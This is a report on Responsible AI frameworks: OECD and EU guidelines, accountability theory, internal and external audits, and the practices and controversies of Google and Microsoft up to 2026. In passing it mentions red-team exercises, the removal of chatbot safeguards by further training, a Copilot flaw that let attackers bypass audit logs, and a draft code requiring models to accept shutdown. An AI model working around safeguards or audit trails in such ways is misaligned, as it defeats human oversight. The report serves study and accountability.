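# Responsible AI Frameworks: From Internal Principles to External Audit and Societal Impact Assessment

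## What Responsible AI frameworks are and what accountability means

A Responsible AI framework is a set of principles, procedures or rules for governing how an organisation builds and uses artificial intelligence (AI). Companies write them for their own staff, and governments write them for public agencies or whole industries. Professional associations, universities and campaign groups have written many more. They mostly address familiar harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can explain. *Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's recruitment software, which systematically discriminated against women.

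Most frameworks start from a short list of principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. The fuller ones also include practices for applying these principles. Jafari and colleagues divide the practices into structural (an ethics board, a senior officer for AI ethics), procedural (audits, impact assessments, standard documentation) and relational (staff training, dialogue with stakeholders).

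The European Union's ethics guidelines for AI show how a principle can be turned into a procedure. In June 2018, the European Commission set up an independent expert group to draft the guidelines (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group presented them on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. One of the seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) is accountability, which means that somebody must answer for a system and its outcomes, assessors must be able to examine its algorithms, data and design, and there must be a route to redress. This is too general for an engineer to apply easily, so the group added a checklist that developers can work through one requirement at a time. Organisations tried it out between June and December 2019, and the High-Level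 Expert Group on AI published the final version in July 2020 as the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). The group meant the list for self-evaluation, so an organisation's own staff fill it in and no outsider has to see their answers.

### The wave of principles, 2016 to 2019

Published AI principles and guidelines were rare until about 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets and found that 88 per cent had appeared after that year. Google and the German software company SAP both published theirs in 2018. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, later gathered 200 documents from 37 countries, 129 of them from 2017 to 2019, according to *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In Jobin and colleagues' collection, 19 documents came from private companies and 18 from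 government agencies. The United States and Britain together supplied more than a third of that collection, and African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies.

On 22 May 2019, ministers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It followed four meetings, between September 2018 and February 2019, of more than 50 experts from ministries, companies, trade unions and universities. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. Forty-two countries adopted them at the outset (AIhub, *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019), and a month later the leaders of the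 G20 group of large economies welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. By May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents.

OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to them make a political commitment to do their best to implement them. A 2024 revision made the accountability principle in the OECD's AI recommendation more specific. The principle now includes keeping datasets, processes and decisions traceable and managing risk through every phase of a system's life. It still does not name a body to which developers must answer.

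### What the guidelines agreed on, and what they left out

To find out whether there was global agreement, Jobin and colleagues coded 84 documents for the values in them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. A follow-up review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) found the same result.

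Despite this agreement, Jobin and colleagues found that issuers differed over what a principle meant, why it mattered, to whom or what it applied and how to carry it out. On transparency, some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others asked for information about data use or a system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Companies also wrote much less often about discrimination than about fairness and bias, although discrimination is the term with legal significance in many countries. Some demands conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, for instance, but they are hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

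The figure for responsibility, 60 of 84 documents, should be read with particular caution. The category covers responsibility, accountability, liability and "acting with integrity", and the documents rarely defined any of these. Some issuers held developers accountable, others designers, institutions or "industry", and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable. The 60 documents therefore shared a vocabulary, but it is much less clear whether they agreed about responsibility.

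Jobin and colleagues also reported that it remained unclear who should enforce such guidelines, though they did not count enforcement mechanisms. AlgorithmWatch, which keeps a public inventory of these guidelines, did count such mechanisms. Its *Ethical AI guidelines* (2019) covered 83 entries, of which 21 were voluntary commitments, quality seals or something similar. Only three of the 21 mentioned any oversight or quality control. A year later, *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) found practical enforcement mechanisms in ten of more than 160 documents. These counts may be somewhat low since, as AlgorithmWatch acknowledged, an organisation can have internal controls that it does not describe in public. But other reviews had similar results. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) found privacy and fairness in 17 documents each, but certification of AI products in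 only four. According to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, 4.5 per cent of the 200 texts that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed proposed legally binding rules. Among texts from governments, which can make law, the share was still only 18.7 per cent.

### Why principles work better in medicine

Several reviewers noticed that the new AI principles resembled the four long used in medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's autonomy and act justly. The resemblance gave the AI principles some authority, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, thought it was misleading. He argued that principles guide conduct in medicine because of the conditions around them, most of which AI development lacks.

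Doctors share the goal of patient health and owe each patient a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in that person's best interests. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Companies and their employees owe such a duty to shareholders, and the people whom a system scores or sorts may want something quite different from what the client who bought it wants. Medicine also has a long professional history, including many scandals that pushed it towards more exact rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated.

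Medicine has had time to work out what its principles require in particular cases, and it does so daily through review committees, professional boards and hospital policies. AI developers have few tested methods for applying a word like "fairness", on which people can reasonably disagree. A negligent doctor may also be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, so the ACM and the IEEE, the two largest professional associations in computing, can expel members but cannot stop them from working. Haas and Gießler give the example of Facebook, Google and Twitter, which did not implement the IEEE's ethical guidelines although many of their engineers were members.

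Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals and drug companies also pursue profit, but says that strict regulation keeps this from overriding the patient's welfare. This places much of the difference between medicine and AI in the law, and his evidence on codes of conduct is consistent with that. One study found that the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software professionals and students. A meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical conduct unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Much of this research comes from outside computing, so it supports the argument by analogy.

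Mittelstadt wanted to keep the principles and add binding accountability structures, independent ethical audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police face recognition. He wrote that the principles-based approach could count as a success if AI ethics ever led to a unified legal framework with clear duties, but he thought stronger legal mechanisms were unlikely in the near term. Five years later the EU's AI Act came into force. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) traces the Act's groundwork to the expert group's guidelines, which suggests that a list of principles can be a step towards enforceable duties if legislators act on it.

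### Accountability as a relation

Accountability is the usual name for what principles need around them, but people use the word very loosely. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, separates two uses. Accountability can be a virtue, so that calling an official accountable praises the official's conduct, or it can be a mechanism through which somebody can call the official to account. Many AI principles read like the virtue, but the mechanism is easier to check for.

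*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on European government, defines the mechanism of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation that has done something, and the forum is the body to which it owes an account, such as a court, a regulator, a legislature, the press or an affected public. For the relation to count as accountability, the actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor must face possible consequences, such as a fine, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation. The actor's obligation may be formal, informal or self-imposed.

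Scholars dispute whether the last condition, the possibility of consequences, is necessary. Some consider reporting, questioning and judgement enough. Bovens requires it because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. For the same reason, he does not treat transparency as a synonym for accountability. A company that publishes a report on its AI systems gives potential forums information they can use, but there is no accountability unless a specific body can question the company about it. Consulting the public before a decision does not qualify either, because people contribute to the choice without judging its results.

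The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and public audit offices can often expose waste and recommend changes but cannot compel them, so they depend on a parliament to pressure the minister. Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell whom to blame. The problem is severe in AI, because responsibility may spread across those who supplied the data, built the model, deployed it and used it. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation accountable.

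Bovens was writing about public bodies, which answer to ministers, parliaments and audit offices. A private AI company answers to fewer forums, and professional peers, who matter so much in medicine, have little power over it.

### Audits, impact assessments and four questions

A forum needs reliable information, and an audit is one way to get it. Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with set standards. How independent an audit is depends largely on who conducts it.

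In an internal audit, employees of the organisation that built or uses the system examine it. They can see code, data and records, and can raise problems before release. However, outsiders rarely see the results and tend not to trust them. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" may be a better word than "audit" when a product team checks its own product.

An external audit is an examination by people outside the organisation, and there are two kinds. In a commissioned audit, the organisation chooses and pays the auditor. In an outsider audit, researchers, journalists or campaigners examine a system without an invitation. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported bias against defendants of colour. Verma and colleagues credit external audits as a whole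 with producing objective reports, but that seems too generous to commissioned audits, because the auditor may hope for more work from the same client.

External auditors are more independent than internal ones but have less access to the system. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only feed inputs to a system and study the outputs. "White-box" access also includes the source code and the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. An auditor may also need the training data. Diakopoulos points out that the right level of access depends on the question. For example, having the parameters helps a great deal in finding out whether further training could remove a chatbot's safeguards.

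An impact assessment is a structured account, usually made before deployment, of whom a system may affect, how, and what will be done about it. Audits can also take place before deployment, but they test a system or an organisation's conduct against a standard, whereas an impact assessment contains a forecast and a set of promises. It can also cover effects on a neighbourhood or a labour market that no test of outputs would detect. In Bovens's terms, a forecast is not yet an account of conduct, but it can become part of one if somebody can later ask whether the organisation kept its promises.

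Four questions therefore apply to every case:

- Who examines the system or the organisation?
- With what access?
- Who learns the result?
- Who can act on it?

With the European checklist, the developer examines itself with as much access as it likes and decides who learns the result, and nobody outside gains any power to act. An outsider audit published in a newspaper may have independent examiners, poor access and a very wide readership. Whether anyone outside gains power to act is often the hardest question to answer, because an audit gives a forum information without obliging it to do anything.

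The move from self-examination to examination by others is only partial. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that the OECD's principles and a similar recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, remain non-binding. By March 2026, 18 countries and the European Union had signed the first international treaty on AI, but it was not yet binding. Even the EU's AI Act leaves much of the checking to companies. Verma and colleagues describe internal audits by developers alongside outside assessment of certain high-risk systems, such as those for biometric identification.

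## Google: published principles, an ethics council and internal audit

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, after months of conflict with its staff over a contract for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. Employees feared the software would help target drone strikes and wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in protest. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures in early April, including those of dozens of senior engineers.

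The letter, which IT-Online (2018) printed, demanded that Google cancel Project Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens of employees resigned in May. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published the principles a few days later, as the Associated Press reported in CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

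### The principles of 2018

Google set out seven objectives. Its AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards, and Google would make it available only for uses that fitted these aims. A second list named four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
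- weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

This fell short of the ban on warfare technology that the employees had asked for. Google said in the same post that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. The new list might not have ruled out Project Maven, because software that sorts drone footage is arguably not a weapon.

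The employees had also asked for enforcement. Google called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions, but it named nobody outside the company who could check whether it followed them. It also promised to be accountable to people by designing systems with opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal, which might help someone challenge a system's output but not Google's decision to build the system.

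### The advisory council of 2019

Google then tried to bring in outside advisers. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed members including the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary afterwards.

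The council would review Google's projects and plans and report on whether any of them broke the principles, but it could not veto them (MIT Technology Review, 2019). This made it a weak forum in Bovens's sense, because its members could ask questions and pass judgement, but the company that had appointed them decided the consequences.

The council lasted nine days. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that more than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove James over her positions on transgender rights and immigration, and that Acquisti declined his seat, saying this was not the right forum for him. On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's announcement, explaining that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment", so the company was ending it and would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

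Critics thought the council was poorly designed, regardless of who sat on it. AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week* quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who doubted that boards of this kind could make progress on hard questions. One expert consulted afterwards by MIT Technology Review said that the members of such a board have other jobs and that it offers insight at best and cover at worst. This expert wanted companies to face real opponents instead of friendly in-house partners. Another, Anna Lauren Hoffmann of the University of Washington, advised Google to give more power to employees who stand with vulnerable groups. Employees had by then helped to end both a Pentagon contract and the council.

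### Internal audit in five stages

In January 2020, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) described an internal audit for products still in development, a more methodical way of applying company principles. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. The first author, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation of which Google is a partner. The researchers acknowledged the criticism that AI principles are vague and provide little accountability, but argued that without a universal standard, auditors could at least measure a product against the principles its maker had declared.

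Much of the method comes from older industries. American law, for example, requires makers of medical devices to keep a "design history file", a record showing that they followed set procedures and assessed the risks at each stage. Raji and colleagues adapted such practices into five stages and illustrated them with an invented consultancy, Company X. Its five principles came from the survey by Jobin and colleagues. One of its two invented clients wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles.

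The first stage, scoping, defines the audit's purpose. The product team gives the auditors its requirements and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors do little work on the system itself at this stage. They write an ethical review, which covers whom the product is likely to affect and how, and a social impact assessment, which covers the severity of the risks and the possible social, economic and cultural harms. Independent experts and members of marginalised groups should take part in the review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. For the photo booth, the auditors at first expect little harm beyond inconvenience or the exclusion of some customers. Errors in the child abuse tool could lead to a death or the separation of a family.

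In the mapping stage, the auditors interview staff, chart the people and steps involved, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences. The smile detector looks less harmless at this stage, because it may not work for people with autism or for people whose culture has different norms about smiling. The child abuse tool can raise false alarms, which overwhelm staff and may break up families that could have recovered, or it can miss cases, which may leave a child injured or dead. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* treats the choice between these errors as a question of values, which auditors cannot answer until the organisation has stated its own.

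The auditors next collect artifacts, which are mostly documents, and use a checklist to confirm that these are complete before testing anything. The documents should include a model card, which records how a model was built, what it is for and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which records how a dataset was collected and what it contains. If documents are missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write them, or they write them themselves. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that 77.8 per cent of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under, and the range of skin tones is even more uneven.

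In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. They might give the smile detector images chosen to confuse it, and run the child abuse tool on varied user profiles to see whether it has learned biased associations with race or social class. They then rank each risk as high, mid or low by how likely it is and how much damage it would do. In the example, the smile detector performs worse for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with Company X's principle of fairness. Both products also put privacy at risk, because the child abuse tool uses data about children and the smile detector uses faces.

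In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles, agree a plan with the engineers for reducing the risks, collect all the documents in a design history file and summarise them in a report. Company X could approve the photo booth after retraining the detector on more varied faces, leaving the automatic trigger off unless customers switch it on, and telling them how it stores their data. It might delay or cancel the child abuse tool.

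*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* explains the method clearly, but its example is an invented company, so it cannot show whether a real one would give up a profitable project on its auditors' advice. Raji and colleagues also do not cover how a company should choose which systems to audit, and they set no threshold for how large a difference in performance between groups is acceptable.

### What insiders can see, and whom they work for

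The main arguments for internal audit are that employees have more access than outsiders and can act earlier. Raji and colleagues noted that companies often protect training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets. Outsiders also tend to examine a system only after launch, when it may already have harmed people. Employees can trace a fault to its source, recommend changes to how the company works and advise it to abandon a product before anyone has used it. The documents they produce could later help external auditors if the company releases them.

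However, internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit, which Raji and colleagues admitted makes objectivity hard to maintain. They warned that audits could become reputation management, and proposed that auditors commit to a fixed, published procedure and watch for their own biases and the organisation's. These steps may help, but they don't protect an auditor whose findings displease an employer. Raji and colleagues also noted that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audit is only one part of a larger system of checks. Google's AI products had no comparable system in 2020.

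A dispute at Google soon showed how vulnerable such employees could be. Two of the nine researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led the company's Ethical AI team. Gebru had also co-written *Gender Shades*, an external audit of face analysis software. In late 2020 she and Mitchell wrote a paper with several colleagues on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She said she would arrange to leave unless the company met several conditions, including explaining the decision. In December Google ended her employment immediately and called it a resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her.

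Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers too late. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Mitchell searched her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google dismissed her in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company. These facts do not establish whether the paper was good or whether Mitchell broke the rules. However, Google was the subject of the criticism, judged its quality and employed the critics. Although the dispute was about publishing research rather than auditing a product, an internal auditor would be in much the same position as Gebru and Mitchell.

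### The revision of 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives with three: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress". It also removed the list of applications that it would not pursue. Google explained the change in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025) without mentioning the list. The company wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. It also pointed to global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI, with companies and governments working together to support national security, among other goals.

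Google's *Our AI Principles* retains parts of the old list in softer form. The company still promises to build applications whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to use oversight that keeps its work in line with international law and human rights. It has dropped the specific commitments on weapons and surveillance. It has also dropped the promise to be accountable to people through explanation and appeal, although it still mentions human oversight and "feedback mechanisms".

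Google reports every year on how it applies the principles. Two of its vice-presidents, Richardson and King (2026), call them "north star standards" for research, products and business decisions in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves model releases, and other internal reviewers examine applications. In 2025, one testing team ran more than 350 exercises in which it tried to provoke harmful behaviour. A council on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, advises management and the board on long-term risks. All its members are senior managers of Google or directors of its parent company, Alphabet, so it lacks the outside perspectives the 2019 council was meant to provide.

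Google also involves some outsiders. It gives the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to models and obtains assessments from firms such as Apollo Research, partly to test whether it is following its separate framework for severe risks from frontier models. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD published, contains the company's own answers to a standard set of questions, chosen by outsiders, about its risk management.

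### Two military decisions in 2026

In the same month as that progress report, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, even though its proposal had been among the successful ones. The decision, made on 11 February 2026, followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google officially blamed a lack of resources, as Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm program* noted. The public learned of the review more than two months later, only because somebody had shown the records to journalists.

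On 27 April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse, but this time Google did not back down. It replied that it was proud to support national security as part of "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

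The protesters were in a weaker position than in 2018, when about 4,000 had signed. Current and former employees interviewed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) blamed layoffs and the growing use of AI to do engineers' work. One, who had resigned over Maven, added that organising had become harder because Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google's competitors had also accepted similar terms, but Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal judge then blocked the designation.

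Some employees left. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google never evaluated the framework of limits and oversight he had drafted for government contracts, and that Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder, insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed". Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October, objecting to both the Pentagon deal and Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. Google won the Nimbus contract in 2021, when the 2018 list was still in force, so the list left room for disputed military business even before Google deleted it. Google has said that the contract is not directed at military work relevant to weapons.

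### Ethics washing and its critics

Ethics washing means using ethical commitments to win trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, developed this criticism in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), arguing that companies and some governments were offering ethics as an easier alternative to binding rules and choosing whichever values suited them. He proposed several conditions for distinguishing serious commitments from such substitutes, including regular participation by outsiders, independent oversight, transparent decisions and a stable list of standards.

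Google does badly on these conditions. Its outside council lasted nine days, its explanation for leaving the drone contest omitted the ethics review, and it rewrote its standards when its view of military work changed. The charge of ethics washing is harder to sustain if it means the principles never affected Google's conduct. Google gave up Maven before publishing them, so that decision can't be credited to them, but the withdrawal from the drone contest is evidence that internal review can stop a project.

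In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted much of the criticism of companies but thought that some critics had gone on to dismiss ethics itself. Moral reasoning can also be used to question a company's aims, including its preference for regulating itself, so critics who equate ethics with corporate publicity give up a useful tool. On a more practical level, published principles do not make a company comply, but they give staff and critics a standard to cite. Raji and colleagues needed one for their audits, and because Google's pledge on weapons had been public, journalists could report in 2025 that the company had dropped it.

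Whether anyone outside Google could have held it to its principles depends on the principle. Data protection authorities and courts can act on privacy and discrimination, but they enforce the law, which applies whether or not Google publishes principles. No regulator was responsible for checking the pledge on weapons. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, but that power is harder to apply to a promise about military customers. The members of the 2019 council could have resigned or spoken out, but Google had no obligation to keep the council. The 2020 audit method gives outsiders no right to see an audit report.

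The Pentagon agreement also includes a promise that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google cannot veto lawful government decisions about how to use the system, and it must help adjust the safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, concluded that the government could do whatever it wanted within the law. Because the work is classified, journalists and researchers are unlikely to find out how the Pentagon uses the models.

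## Microsoft: a company standard with internal impact assessments

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The following year it wrote an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, to turn them into requirements for product teams. In June 2022 it published the second version, along with the form and guide its teams used for impact assessments. These documents were edited copies of rules that Microsoft's engineers had to follow, whereas Google's researchers had described how an internal audit could work.

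The *Responsible AI Standard, v2* sets 17 goals (Microsoft, 2022). Nine apply to every AI system, and the others depend on what the system does. In a post announcing the release, Microsoft (2022) explained that the Standard breaks each principle into goals and each goal into requirements, and lists tools that can help with particular requirements. Accountability, for example, includes goals for impact assessment, data governance and human oversight.

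### One system's impact assessment

In its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide*, Microsoft (2022) shows how to fill in the form for an invented system called HEROS. HEROS predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds and administrators can schedule nurses' shifts. Its developers trained it on one hospital's records of patients, operations and staffing.

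A team starts the assessment early, usually while it is still defining the product. It describes the system, names the people who will review the assessment and lists every use it can think of, however outlandish. The HEROS team lists five uses, two of which it intends, allocating beds and scheduling shifts. It also foresees two uses that it hasn't designed or tested the system for: a hospital might refuse treatment when HEROS predicts that beds will be full, and an insurer might refuse to pay for a stay longer than predicted. The fifth is misuse by hospital staff, who might hack the system to change nurses' shifts.

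The team then checks these uses against three triggers on the form, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* that Microsoft (2022) published with the guide. A use is a "Sensitive Use" if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities (including access to healthcare), cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The HEROS team decides that all five uses are sensitive and reports them to the Office of Responsible AI, the central department that oversees the Standard. It also checks the office's list of Restricted Uses, which are subject to specific limits, and finds that none applies.

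For each intended use, the team lists the people the system may affect and how each might benefit or be harmed. The HEROS team separates scheduled surgery patients from emergency patients, because the system may be less accurate in emergencies, when injuries vary more and medical histories are often missing. The team leaves out past patients, whose anonymised data trained the system, reasoning that HEROS cannot affect them. A scheduled patient might benefit by being able to plan childcare. But if HEROS allocated beds without human approval, or if staff misread its predictions, the patient might not keep a bed long enough to recover.

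Another possible harm concerns patients on low incomes. If they have tended to leave hospital early for financial reasons, HEROS may predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill. The team deals with this under the Standard's goal on allocating resources and opportunities, which requires it to:

1. identify the groups at risk and check whether the data include enough people from them
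2. write down the largest difference it will accept between the rates at which groups receive beds
3. test the system against that target and reconsider the design to reduce the difference
4. record any "justifiable factors" behind a remaining difference, and tell customers about both

The Standard makes the team commit in writing to a figure for the largest acceptable difference between groups, which reviewers can compare with the test results. Like Raji and colleagues, the Standard does not say what that figure should be. This goal also does not require a team that misses its target to hold the system back.

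Teams also don't have to speak to the people affected. Microsoft recommends working with members of the groups at risk but only requires teams to identify those groups. In the HEROS example, the employees think up the harms themselves and may miss some. Another of the Standard's goals covers systems that work less well for some groups, a fault that the *Gender Shades* audit found in Microsoft's face analysis software in 2018.

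### Who can approve or refuse a system

Before development starts, the team must get approval from every reviewer its part of the company requires. Each reviewer signs the form to confirm that people with different expertise contributed to it, and can add comments. At a minimum, a product manager verifies that the assessment is complete. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, when adding an intended use, and before each new release stage.

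The Office of Responsible AI has more say over Sensitive Uses. If a system needs extra quality checks for such a use and cannot meet its release criteria, the office reviews the results and decides how to proceed. This would allow the office to refuse release or to relax the criteria, since the Standard only requires a record of any changes to them. Under several other goals, a team that misses its criteria agrees with its reviewers on a plan for managing the shortfall until it can meet them.

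When Microsoft released the Standard, it announced that it would retire face analysis features meant to infer people's emotions and attributes such as age and gender. According to the guide, inferring emotions this way is doubtful because an emotion is an internal state, so pictures of people smiling are poor evidence of what they feel.

Microsoft's own staff make all these decisions, and outsiders see little of the reasoning. Teams must publish information for customers about a system's capabilities and limitations, but they need not publish the impact assessment, whereas Canadian government departments must publish theirs. If a hospital sent a patient home too early because of HEROS, the patient would probably never learn that the system's developers had foreseen this.

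Internal reviewers also depend on the company for their jobs. In March 2023 Schiffer and Newton reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that the company had eliminated its ethics and society team while cutting 10,000 jobs. The team had helped designers and engineers apply the principles to products. It had about 30 members in 2020, but only about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. At a meeting about that reorganisation, a vice-president told the team that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. The Office of Responsible AI, which set the rules, remained, and Microsoft responded that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in its product teams. Even so, it dismissed these specialists while it was adding OpenAI's models to its search engine and office software.

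### What the annual report discloses

Microsoft published its third annual account of the programme, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, on 1 September 2026. It describes a rewritten Standard, with separate requirements for AI models, the platforms customers build on, and finished applications. Further requirements apply in particular situations, such as emotionally sensitive conversations or the use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. For the first time, the Standard also covers AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the Responsible AI Council, a group of senior managers that oversees the programme.

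The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 per cent of the latest cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30 per cent involved systems Microsoft built for particular customers. One review covered Copilot Health, a chatbot service that can use a person's medical records. The reviewers worried that it might rely on poor sources or fail to ask for important details. Someone with calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which can raise the risk of a blood clot. The developers designed the service to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it before Microsoft offered it to selected American adults in May 2026.

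The report's chapter on development and release explains the process but does not state in how many Sensitive Use cases the office refused permission or demanded changes, so readers cannot tell how often a review alters a product. Test results are often vague too. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, showed "a higher degree of resistance" to several risks, but Microsoft gives neither a score nor a point of comparison. Employees who checked more than 2,000 images from one of the company's image generators found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. Microsoft is more precise about productivity, reporting that its human resources staff handled 20 per cent more cases with an AI assistant.

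Microsoft discloses some failures. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault, and corrected it. The company has also had AI systems tested by outside firms and government institutes, including specialists in biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but the chapter does not give their findings.

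In the same month, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models' behavior. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

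### What management standards check

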